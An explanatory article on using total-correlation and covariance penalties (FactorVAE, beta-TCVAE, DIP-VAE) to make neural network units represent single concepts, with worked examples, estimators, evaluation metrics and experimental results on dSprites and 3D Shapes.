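# Total-correlation and decorrelation penalties as tools for separating neurons

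## Neurons, concepts and statistical dependence

An artificial neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, which the network calculates from the previous layer. To understand what a trained network has learned, researchers would like to interpret each neuron separately, with one representing redness, for example, and another representing dogs' ears. They often cannot, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

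One proposed remedy is to train with a penalty that grows as the neurons become more dependent on one another, in the hope that statistically independent neurons will each represent a single concept. Decorrelation penalties use covariance, the simplest measure of dependence. Total-correlation penalties use a stricter measure that also includes dependence found only among three or more neurons.

### Units and concepts

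A *unit* is one coordinate of a network's internal representation. It can be a neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) or a latent variable in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. A *concept* is a property of the input that a unit might represent, such as the colour blue or the position of an object. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of trained networks, usually call this a "feature". Researchers who study disentangled representations, in which each unit varies with one property of the data and not with the others, call it a "factor of variation".

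*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated inputs may therefore be responding to a coherent concept that the observer doesn't recognise.

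A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Under Barez and colleagues' fairly demanding definition of monosemanticity, a neuron stands for "blue" if its activation is large whenever the word "blue" comes up and close to zero otherwise, and if changing the activation by hand pushes the network's output towards or away from blue-related things. Their definition of a polysemantic neuron requires that it be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and also that intervening on it alter behaviour connected with both.

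*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known polysemantic neuron, unit 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite the neuron as strongly as possible contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared property such as a rounded shape with two bright spots. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, too many to examine one by one. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might either "unfold" a trained network into purer units or train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons, and they noted that the disentanglement literature was already working on essentially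 this problem.

### Two causes of polysemantic units

Suppose a network has two units and needs to represent two concepts, a and b. It could set

z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b.

Both units respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. The network still has room for both concepts, since half the sum of the units gives a and half the difference gives b. Each concept has a *direction*, the pattern of activity that it adds across the units, here (1, 1) for a and (1, −1) for b. These directions are perpendicular but lie at 45 degrees to the axes, which are the units themselves. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees would make each unit carry one concept. The network lacks *axis alignment*, which means that concept directions coincide with individual units.

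Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in some representations one can apply any invertible linear map to the activations and undo it in the next layer's weights. The network then computes the same function with completely different units, so asking what a single unit means is pointless. Many layers, however, apply an activation function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis may encourage concepts to line up with neurons, but it does not guarantee this.

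If the same two units represent three concepts, no rotation can give each concept its own unit, because three directions cannot all be perpendicular in a plane. Representing more concepts than there are units is called *superposition*. When one concept is present, the others seem slightly present too, because their directions overlap. This overlap rarely does harm if the concepts are *sparse*, meaning that each is present in an input with only a small probability p. For example, if p is 0.01 and the concepts are independent, two given concepts occur together in one input out of ten thousand.

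Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network. They trained it to compress five concepts of differing importance into two units and then reconstruct all five. The output passed through a ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and so can filter out weak interference. When the concepts were present all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the concepts were sparse, it stored more than two in geometric arrangements.

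Superposition makes at least some units polysemantic, because there are more concepts than units. But units can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the sum-and-difference example shows. People easily confuse the two because they observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is the most popular explanation for them. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone cannot establish. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every concept. The distinction affects what a training penalty can achieve. If there are enough units, an ideal arrangement exists and the penalty only has to lead the network to it. Under superposition no such arrangement exists, so somebody has to add units or accept that the network will drop concepts.

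### Covariance, independence and total correlation

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the activations of n units, μᵢ for the average of zᵢ over inputs and σᵢ for its standard deviation. E means an average over inputs. The covariance of two units is

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = E[(zᵢ − μᵢ)(zⱼ − μⱼ)].

It is positive when the units tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. In training, one estimates it from a batch of examples. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation,

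ρᵢⱼ = Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ),

which lies between −1 and 1. Doubling a unit's activations doubles its covariance with every other unit and leaves its correlations unchanged. *Decorrelation* means making the covariance of every pair zero.

A decorrelation penalty removes only linear dependence. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, describe covariance as a measure of linear redundancy. If one unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, the first completely determines the second, yet their covariance is zero because the cases at −1 and 1 cancel.

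Independence is a condition on whole distributions. Units are *pairwise independent* if, for every pair,

p(zᵢ, zⱼ) = p(zᵢ) p(zⱼ),

so that knowing one unit of a pair tells you nothing about the other. They are *mutually independent* if

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁) p(z₂) ⋯ p(zₙ),

so that even knowing all the other units together tells you nothing about the remaining one. Mutual independence implies pairwise independence, and pairwise independence implies zero covariance (given finite variances). Neither implication runs backwards. "Independent" without a qualifier means mutually independent.

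*Total correlation*, or TC, measures how far the units are from mutual independence. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the joint distribution to the product of the separate ones:

TC(z) = KL( p(z₁, …, zₙ) ‖ p(z₁) ⋯ p(zₙ) ) = E[ log p(z₁, …, zₙ) − log p(z₁) − ⋯ − log p(zₙ) ].

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so TC is zero exactly when the units are independent. An equivalent form uses entropy H, the average information in a variable:

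TC(z) = H(z₁) + ⋯ + H(zₙ) − H(z₁, …, zₙ).

Total correlation is the information the units would carry if they were independent, minus the information they actually carry. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* traces the first detailed discussions of total correlation to Watanabe in 1960, and notes that McGill had described the same quantity in 1954 without naming it.

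Two small cases show how the measures differ. Take first two units with a joint Gaussian distribution and correlation ρ. A Gaussian variable has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), and the pair has joint entropy ½ ln[(2πe)² σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²)]. Subtract the joint entropy from the sum of the separate ones and everything cancels except the factor with ρ:

TC = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

The total correlation of two jointly Gaussian units with correlation ρ is −0.5 ln(1 − ρ²). This is 0.144 nats at ρ = 0.5, 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9, and 0 at ρ = 0. Decorrelating jointly Gaussian units therefore makes them independent.

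The second case has three binary units. The first two are fair coins, and the third is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they agree. Any two of the units take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so every pair is independent and every covariance is zero. But any two units determine the third, so the triple takes only four values, all equally likely, and has 2 bits of entropy. Three independent fair bits would have 3, so the TC is 1 bit. *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010) presents the same calculation but calls TC "multi-information". A covariance penalty on these units is already at its minimum, and so is a penalty on pairwise dependence.

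Total correlation (TC) is stricter than covariance but much harder to compute. Covariance needs one average per pair of units, while exact TC needs the full joint distribution, which has ten billion cells for ten units with ten distinguishable levels each. Training against TC therefore requires an approximation.

### Barlow and Schmidhuber

The idea that a good representation contains little redundancy comes from neuroscience. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) offered three hypotheses about the purpose of the relays between the sense organs and the brain. One was that they recode incoming messages to reduce redundancy, the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused, while losing comparatively little information.

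Barlow's own small example shows that such a code need not produce simple units. Two fibres, A and B, enter a relay, and two, X and Y, leave it. To use fewer impulses, the relay assigns the most common input to silence in both outputs and the rarest to firing in both. Suppose A and B are each fairly infrequent and B almost never fires without A. The most common input is then silence and the rarest is B alone, so one output fibre fires exactly when A and B differ. Barlow remarked that nobody could adequately describe that fibre in terms of either input alone.

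Suppose that 81% of the time neither input fires, 9% of the time A fires alone, 9% of the time both fire, and 1% of the time B fires alone. The inputs are dependent, with a TC of 0.21 bits. After recoding, X fires when exactly one input does, which is 10% of the time, and Y fires whenever B does, also 10%. X and Y fire together 1% of the time, which is 10% of 10%, so they are independent. If the concepts of interest are "A fires" and "B fires", the relay has made its outputs independent, but X represents neither concept.

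Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) gave up much of the original position. Barlow argued that the typical redundancy-reducing code spreads each input over many neurons, which are active often and at the same time, so in general no neuron is active only for one particular input. This makes it hard for the brain to count how often something occurs, which it must do to learn. Barlow still thought that finding the statistical structure of the input was essential, but now held that the code should make hidden redundancy explicit instead of removing it.

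In machine learning, *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) gave the idea a form close to the modern penalties. The paper set out to learn codes that are both *invertible*, so that one can reconstruct the input, and *factorial*, meaning that the code symbols are mutually independent and the probability of an input equals the product of their probabilities. One motivating example, which already links independent units to meaningful ones, concerned images of several objects whose positions vary independently. Neighbouring pixels that belong to one object are correlated, so a factorial code should keep them in the same unit and represent the positions of different objects with different code symbols.

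The method trains two kinds of network with opposite objectives. Each unit has a predictor, which receives the activations of all the other units and learns to predict that unit's activation with the smallest squared error. The units learn to make the same error as large as possible. A unit can become unpredictable only by carrying information that the others lack. Schmidhuber stressed that the predictors should be nonlinear, because a linear predictor cannot detect an exclusive-or relation between units, so training would not push the units to remove it.

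The experiments were very small. With four units and sixteen equally frequent four-bit inputs, nine of ten runs produced a factorial code. When each of the sixteen patterns had its own input line instead, only one of ten runs did. When there were more units than the inputs required, the extra units had constant output in successful runs.

These results show that training can make units more independent, but they don't establish what the units mean. With sixteen equally frequent patterns, every one-to-one assignment of patterns to four-bit codes is factorial, and there are about 21 trillion such assignments. Only 384 of them give each input bit its own unit (24 orderings of the bits, times 16 choices of which to flip). A run that learns any other assignment still meets Schmidhuber's criterion, even though at least some of its units respond to mixtures of bits.

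### Variational autoencoders

The later total-correlation penalties mostly act on a *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. Its *encoder* is a network that takes an input x and returns a mean and a variance for each latent variable. These define a distribution q(z|x), usually Gaussian, from which training draws a *latent code* z. The *decoder*, a second network, takes z and returns a distribution p(x|z) over possible inputs, which should give the original x a high probability. The designer also fixes a *prior* p(z), a reference distribution for codes, usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. For each input, training minimises

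−E[log p(x|z)] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

where the average is over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first part is the reconstruction error. The KL term charges the encoder for moving a code's distribution away from the prior, which it must do if the code is to carry any information about x. Pooling q(z|x) over the whole data set gives the *aggregate posterior* q(z), and it is in this pooled distribution that the latent variables may or may not be independent. Because the prior has independent coordinates, the ordinary KL term already contains some pressure towards independence, and one can split the term so that the total correlation of q(z) appears as a separate part.

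### The argument from independence to single concepts

Reconstruction keeps information in the code, and a penalty makes the units independent. The case for expecting single-concept units from this combination has three premises:

1. The concepts behind the data vary independently of one another.
2. The network keeps the information about them, so that one could recover every concept from the units taken together.
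3. If independent units carry all the information about independent concepts, then units and concepts must match one to one, apart from their order and scale.

These premises imply that a network under a strong enough independence penalty has monosemantic units. Premise 1 is a claim about the world, and it is easy to doubt because, for example, cars appear on roads far more often than they would by chance. If two concepts are dependent, the units that match them are also dependent, so the penalty pushes the network away from the representation its designer wants. Barlow's fibres are an example of this.

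Premise 2 is needed because a network can satisfy the independence penalty by representing nothing, since a unit that never changes is independent of everything. Reconstruction error prevents this in a VAE, but a classifier is trained only on labels and can discard any information it does not need to predict them. The number of units also matters, because a one-to-one match is impossible when there are more concepts than units.

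Premise 3 is a mathematical claim, and it is false as stated. In Schmidhuber's four-bit problem, the input bits are independent, yet nearly all factorial codes that lose no information mix them. For a smaller example, suppose one unit encodes the first of two fair coins and another encodes whether the coins differ. The units are independent and together they determine both coins, but the second unit matches neither coin. The argument needs a further assumption about the concepts or the network that rules out such mixtures.

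## Total correlation penalties: FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, the two best-known total-correlation penalties, both appeared in 2018 as improvements on the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues. A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder that multiplies the KL term in its training objective by a weight β larger than 1. Raising β often produces latent variables that each control something recognisable, such as the position of an object, but it also makes the reconstructions worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced both effects to the KL term, which grows with the dependence between the latent variables and with the information they hold about the input. A designer who wants independent latent variables would therefore prefer to penalise only the dependence.

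### What the KL term contains

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the term into three parts. Number the N training inputs, pick a number n at random, and write q(z|n) for the encoder's distribution on input n. The aggregate posterior q(z) is the average of these N distributions, and the KL term averaged over the data is E[log q(z|n) − log p(z)]. Now add and subtract log q(z), do the same with the sum of the log q(zⱼ) over units, and use the fact that the prior is a product of one-dimensional priors p(zⱼ). The terms regroup as

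E[log q(z|n) − log q(z)] + E[log q(z) − Σⱼ log q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ E[log q(zⱼ) − log p(zⱼ)],

which is

I(z; n) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

I(z; n) is the *index-code mutual information*, which measures how much information a code carries about which input produced it. It is zero if the encoder ignores its input and at most ln N for a data set of N images, or about 13.5 nats for 737,280 images. The middle part is the total correlation of the aggregate posterior. The last part, the *dimension-wise KL*, compares each unit's distribution with its prior. It keeps the units in a standard range and shape but does not constrain how they relate to one another.

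Suppose that two units, pooled over the data, are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and that on any single input the encoder adds noise of variance 0.05 to each. The average KL is then 3.00 nats, made up of 2.17 nats of information, 0.83 nats of TC and no dimension-wise KL. If the units were uncorrelated, with the same variances and noise, the KL would still be 3.00 nats, but all of it would be information. So even an ordinary VAE has a reason to avoid dependent units, because they convey less information for the same KL penalty. Multiplying the whole KL by β = 4 quadruples the penalty on both TC and information.

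Kim and Mnih therefore expect disentanglement to peak at some β above 1 and to fall once the code holds too little to recover the concepts. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) describe a severe case of that decline in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. They measured how much the decoder's output changes when a single unit moves across its usual range. For a β-VAE, the average effect was 0.133 on images but only 0.043 on tables of mixed data, and the effect correlated at −0.886 with reconstruction error.

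FactorVAE leaves the ordinary VAE objective alone and adds a separate penalty with weight γ. It minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) + γ TC(z).

β-TCVAE puts its own weight on each of the three parts:

−E[log p(x|z)] + α I(z; n) + β TC(z) + λ Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

In practice, α and λ are both set to 1. The ordinary KL term already includes TC with weight 1, so FactorVAE with weight γ has the same objective as β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ. Chen and colleagues also tried α = 0, which removes the penalty on information, and a flexible prior, which roughly amounts to dropping the dimension-wise KL. Neither made a significant difference. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies the version with α = λ = 1 to simulated fluid flows.

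### Two ways to estimate total correlation

The two methods differ in how they estimate TC. The aggregate posterior is a mixture of N Gaussians, one for each input, so evaluating it at a single code takes a pass through the whole data set. Averaging over the current batch is faster, but when Kim and Mnih tried this with ten units and batches as large as 10,000, they got negative estimates of TC, which cannot be negative. The encoder's Gaussians become narrow during training, so a code from an input outside the batch lands far from all the Gaussians in the batch, and the estimated joint density there is almost zero. The product of the units' separate densities is much less affected, because it behaves like a mixture of Gaussians centred on every combination of the batch's coordinates.

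FactorVAE avoids evaluating densities altogether. It needs only samples, and it proceeds as follows.

1. Take a batch of inputs and draw one code for each. These are samples from q(z). (They are noisy draws, and the encoder's means can behave differently.)
2. Take a second batch of codes and shuffle each unit's values across the batch separately, so that a code might get its first coordinate from one image and its second from another. This preserves the distribution of every unit and destroys the relations between them, which gives approximate samples from the product q(z₁) ⋯ q(zₙ).
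3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to output the probability D(z) that a code is unshuffled.
4. Estimate TC as the average of log[ D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ] over unshuffled codes, and update the autoencoder to lower it.

The last step is the *density-ratio trick*. With equal numbers of shuffled and unshuffled codes, the output D of the best possible discriminator is q(z) divided by the sum of q(z) and the product of the marginals. D / (1 − D) is then the ratio of the two densities, and the average of its logarithm is, by definition, TC. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every code gives an estimate of zero. Like Schmidhuber's predictors, the discriminator is nonlinear and trained against the encoder, and it can detect forms of dependence that covariance misses. Kim and Mnih used a discriminator with six layers of 1,000 neurons and found training stable with batches of 64 for ten units.

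The discriminator's estimate of the TC is too low because it misses some of the dependence between latent variables. Kim and Mnih compared the estimate with the true TC on one data set and found that it was consistently too low. The true TC still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the gradients were good enough to reduce it. In *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018) found that classifiers underestimate KL divergences even when trained to optimality. They also used a discriminator of this kind to train autoencoders with 1,000 and 10,000 latent variables. These models did poorly on coloured digits and failed completely on photographs of faces, whereas ordinary VAEs still worked because they left the surplus variables unused.

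The trick has a rough limit. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers typically work well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and are often severely inaccurate above it. More data hardly helps, since an exponential increase in samples reduced the error only linearly. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) still treats 20 nats and above as the hard regime, although its own method gives competitive estimates there. The TC of ten latent variables can easily stay below that limit, but the TC of a hidden layer may not. For example, a thousand jointly Gaussian neurons that form 500 independent pairs, with a correlation of 0.3 within each pair, have a TC of 23.6 nats.

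β-TCVAE has no discriminator. Its estimator, *minibatch-weighted sampling*, takes the code z⁽ⁱ⁾ drawn for each input nᵢ in a batch of M and evaluates its density under the encoder's distributions for all M inputs, including its own:

E[log q(z)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ log[ (1/(NM)) Σₖ q( z⁽ⁱ⁾ | nₖ ) ].

Repeating the calculation for each unit alone gives an estimate of each E[log q(zⱼ)], and subtracting their sum from the estimate of E[log q(z)] gives an estimate of TC. The density can't collapse towards zero as it did in Kim and Mnih's attempt, because the sum over the batch always includes the code's own input. The weight is 1/(NM) instead of 1/M to account for this input being in the batch by design rather than by chance.

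Chen and colleagues show that the estimate of E[log q(z)] is biased downwards, which can make the estimated TC much too high. If the encoder ignores its input, all the Gaussians coincide and every log density comes out too low by ln N, which is about 13.5 nats for 737,280 images. TC subtracts each unit's log density from the joint one, so with ten units a net nine of these errors remain, and the estimate is about 122 nats when the true value is zero. Much of this bias is harmless in training, because N and M only add a constant to the log density and so don't affect the gradient. The remaining gradient is that of the TC the batch would have if it were the entire data set. Kim and Mnih report trying essentially this, by drawing codes from the batch's own mixture, and getting a trade-off no better than β-VAE's. Chen and colleagues did get an improvement, using large batches to limit the bias,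 and then found that smaller ones also worked.

Minibatch stratified sampling, an alternative in the same paper, is unbiased for q(z) but still biased for its logarithm, and it performed about the same. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another unbiased version that spreads the weight evenly over the other inputs in the batch, and proves that its weights vary less. By the paper's formula, the reduction is about 6% for ten data points in batches of three, the case it simulated, but about three parts in a hundred million for 737,280 images in batches of 128, so the change matters only for small data sets.

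### Scoring the codes

Researchers compare methods on artificial images whose underlying concepts are known. The metric of Higgins and colleagues fixes one concept, such as size, and generates pairs of images that share it and differ at random in everything else. It averages the absolute differences between the paired images' codes and trains a linear classifier to identify the fixed concept from the average. Kim and Mnih object that a linear classifier can combine units, so spreading a concept over several units need not lower the score. They also found that a code can omit a concept and still get a perfect score, because the classifier identifies the missing concept by elimination. One β-VAE scored 100% on horizontal position, vertical position, size and orientation, although it had units for only the first three.

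Their replacement, usually called the *FactorVAE metric*, also fixes one concept and varies the others, but it encodes a whole batch. It divides each unit's values by their standard deviation over the full data, so that scale doesn't matter, and picks the unit with the lowest variance. After many repetitions, it assigns each unit to the concept that was most often fixed when that unit had the lowest variance. The score is the fraction of repetitions in which this assignment gives the right concept. Guessing at random among K concepts would score 1/K.

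Chen and colleagues proposed the *mutual information gap*, or MIG. For each concept vₖ, find the unit that carries the most information about it and the unit that carries the second most. Take the difference, divide by the entropy of the concept, and average over the K concepts:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the first- and second-placed units for that concept. The result lies between 0 and 1. A high value requires one unit that is informative about the concept and no other unit that shares the information.

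Both metrics reward axis alignment, as the sum-and-difference code shows. Let the units be a + b and a − b, where a and b are independent and have the same symmetric distribution. The two units carry equal information about a and equal information about b, so the mutual information gap is zero for both. If either a or b is fixed, the two units vary by the same amount, so which one has the lower measured variance is random. The FactorVAE metric is therefore about one half, which is chance level for two concepts. Rotating the code by 45 degrees would bring both metrics to their maximum without adding any information.

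Whether a network ranks above or below most others can depend on the metric. Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs and looked for the one on which MIG and the older metric disagreed most. The older metric ranked that model above 75% of the models, while MIG ranked it above only 26%. The model had two units for rotation, which turned the object in opposite directions, and its position units did not line up with the horizontal and vertical axes.

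### The experiments

Most of the evidence comes from 2D Shapes, also known as dSprites. It has 737,280 small black-and-white images of a square, an oval or a heart, in every combination of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. The concepts are therefore independent by construction, which should make this dataset an especially favorable test of whether independence penalties lead to single-concept units.

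Kim and Mnih trained each model with ten random seeds. At their best settings, γ = 40 and β = 4, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on their metric and β-VAE about 0.73, both with a reconstruction error of around 45. Both methods could find position and size but had trouble with orientation and shape, β-VAE especially, and neither captured shape robustly. Kim and Mnih attribute this partly to the Gaussian latent variables, which are poorly suited to shape because it takes three discrete values. On 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 coloured scenes, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3515 against 3570).

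The penalty can lower the model's log-likelihood, an effect that reconstruction error doesn't show. On 2D Shapes, the best FactorVAE had a log-likelihood of −51.9, against −46.1 for the best β-VAE and −43.3 for an ordinary VAE. On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE had a higher log-likelihood than β-VAE.

Chen and colleagues tested on dSprites and on synthetic faces that vary in pose and lighting. On dSprites they treated shape as noise, which removes the hardest concept from the test. β-TCVAE generally had the highest median MIG, but about half of its runs could score poorly. With fully connected networks, FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites, whereas Kim and Mnih found the opposite with convolutional networks.

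The same paper offers the most direct evidence that lower TC goes with better separation. For each value of β, Chen and colleagues averaged TC and MIG over 40 random initialisations and plotted one against the other. The correlation was strongly negative among β-TCVAE models and weaker among β-VAE models. Because each point is an average for one penalty weight, the plot shows that stronger penalties lowered TC and raised MIG together, but not that the network with lower TC has purer units when two are trained with the same penalty. Somebody choosing a network would want to know this because runs vary so much.

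Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained the three models again with ten seeds each. The table gives the averages across seeds, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Data and metric | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.07 | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| dSprites, FactorVAE metric | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.12 |
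| 3D Shapes, MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.24 |
| 3D Shapes, FactorVAE metric | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.87 ± 0.14 |

The direct TC penalties score higher in most rows, but the margin is about the size of the variation between runs or less. On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE scores slightly below β-VAE on the FactorVAE metric. A MIG of 0.18 is far below what one unit per concept would score, even on data built to suit the method.

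Simon and colleagues also tested whether the pressure toward independence was responsible for the separation they did find. In a standard VAE, the encoder adds noise to each unit separately. They replaced this with a more flexible distribution, in which the noise can be correlated across units, and left the objective unchanged. The β-VAE's MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3D Shapes. They attribute VAEs' success to independence combined with separate noise, which they say pushes each unit to change the image in a direction perpendicular to the others. They argue that a more flexible encoder should, if anything, match the independent prior better. Rosca and colleagues had found no such improvement in their own models, so the flexible encoder's TC may not have been lower. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a TC penalty alone produces the separation.

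### Reaching zero by collapse

Kim and Mnih warn that low TC is necessary but not sufficient for separating independent concepts. They compare models at equal reconstruction error to rule out codes that have zero TC only because they carry no information about the input.

In another of their examples, all units but one collapse to the prior, which means that the encoder returns the prior for them whatever the input. The collapsed units are noise, independent of each other and of the remaining unit, so TC is again zero. The remaining unit can still carry information about several concepts. Suppose, for instance, that the data have two independent concepts, a and b, each a digit from 0 to 9, and that the remaining unit takes the value 10a + b. A decoder can recover both digits exactly, so the reconstruction error can be low even though the unit responds to two unrelated concepts.

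MIG also fails to detect the problem here. The unit has all the information about a and no other unit has any, so the gap for a is 1, and the same is true for b. A completely polysemantic unit thus gets a perfect score, because MIG doesn't penalize a unit for encoding several concepts as long as no other unit encodes them. The FactorVAE metric does detect the problem. It first discards collapsed units, so the one remaining unit always has the lowest variance. The metric's classifier therefore predicts the same concept every time and is right only half the time.

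A later theorem shows that, without further assumptions, independent units can mix concepts even when none of them has collapsed.

### Penalties between groups of units

Work from 2025 asks whether every unit should be independent of every other in the first place. Li and colleagues divide the units into G groups and penalise only the dependence between groups:

PC(z) = KL( q(z) ‖ q(group 1) ⋯ q(group G) ).

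They call this quantity *partial correlation* (the term has a different meaning in ordinary statistics). It equals TC when each group has one unit, and it is always zero when there is only one group.

Their test used 805 images of a square in five sizes. The square never appears in certain areas at the top and bottom, which makes its horizontal and vertical positions dependent, while its size is independent of both. A β-TCVAE with four units mixed size and position. A model with two groups of two units, trained with the new penalty, put position in one group and size in the other. After alignment with the true values, this model's codes explained 54% of the variance in those values, against 33% for β-TCVAE, and an adapted MIG rose from 0.36 to 0.49. On photographs of faces, a model with fully independent units had one unit for background colour, so it could vary that colour only along a single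 line through the space of colours. Groups of two or three units covered far more of that space.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up the "stereotype" of one unit for each meaning. Several units may share a meaning, and several interdependent meanings may share a unit. This may well be true of data, but allowing for it makes the penalty less useful for interpreting neurons. PC does not affect how concepts are arranged inside a group, so a group can be interpretable even when each of its units mixes concepts. Researchers also have to choose the number and size of the groups in advance, usually without knowing which concepts belong together.

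Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, study the same kind of penalty and call the size of the groups, suitably normalised, the granularity. They trained more than 100,000 models and looked for the granularity with the best evidence lower bound, the VAE's measure of fit to the data. The best granularity was high for small networks, lower for medium-sized ones and high again for large ones, forming a V-shaped curve. Their explanation is that a unit in a small network has too little capacity to represent a complex concept alone, while a large network learns concepts too complex for one Gaussian variable. They infer that the usual TC penalty, with groups of one, favours simple concepts. The curve shows which granularity fits the data best, but a model can fit well without interpretable units. They base the claim about simple and complex concepts largely on inspecting generated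 images.

*Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE* (Chen, Wang and Zou, 2022), an earlier preprint on the idea, points out another problem with groups of one unit. If the network has plenty of capacity, a single unit may blend several independent concepts. Penalizing TC doesn't prevent this, because TC measures only the dependence between units.

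## Covariance penalties on latent codes: DIP-VAE

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have to approximate total correlation, and their estimates can be far off. Covariance is easier to estimate, because it can be computed directly from a batch of codes for every pair of latent dimensions. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) built a penalty from covariance in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* and named their method DIP-VAE, for "disentangled inferred prior".

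### From a factorized prior to a covariance matrix

A VAE's prior is usually *factorized*, meaning its units are independent. Kumar and colleagues want the aggregate posterior q(z) to be factorized too. Ordinary VAE training already pushes in this direction, because q(z) would equal the prior p(z) if the decoder perfectly reproduced the data distribution and the encoder inverted the decoder. In practice, the decoder's distribution can stay far from the data's, and training can stop at a poor solution. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a term that directly penalizes the distance between q(z) and p(z).

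The natural distance is KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ), which equals the total correlation plus the dimension-wise KL. But it has no closed form, and estimating it would require a third network trained against the encoder, much like the discriminator in FactorVAE. Kumar and colleagues wanted to avoid this often unstable training, so they match moments (averages of products of the units' values) instead. Under the prior, every unit has variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0, so matching the second moments means pulling the codes' covariance matrix towards the identity.

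A β-VAE also pulls this matrix towards the identity, but it does so by pushing the mean of each image's code towards 0 and its variance towards 1, which erases information about the image. DIP-VAE's extra penalty applies only to the pooled codes, so different images can keep different codes.

### The two objectives

Write mᵢ(x) and sᵢ²(x) for the mean and variance that the encoder returns for unit i on input x. The sampled value zᵢ is the mean plus noise of that variance. Because the noise is separate for each unit, over the whole data set

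Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Cov(mᵢ, mⱼ) for i ≠ j, and Var(zᵢ) = Var(mᵢ) + E[sᵢ²].

Noise adds to the variances but not to the covariances. DIP-VAE-I penalises the covariance matrix of the means. It minimises

VAE loss + λod Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(mᵢ, mⱼ)² + λd Σᵢ (Var(mᵢ) − 1)².

DIP-VAE-II penalises the covariance matrix of the sampled codes:

VAE loss + λod Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)² + λd Σᵢ (Var(zᵢ) − 1)².

The weight λod applies to the off-diagonal entries of the matrix and λd to the diagonal ones. Without the diagonal penalty, the encoder could reduce every covariance by shrinking its means.

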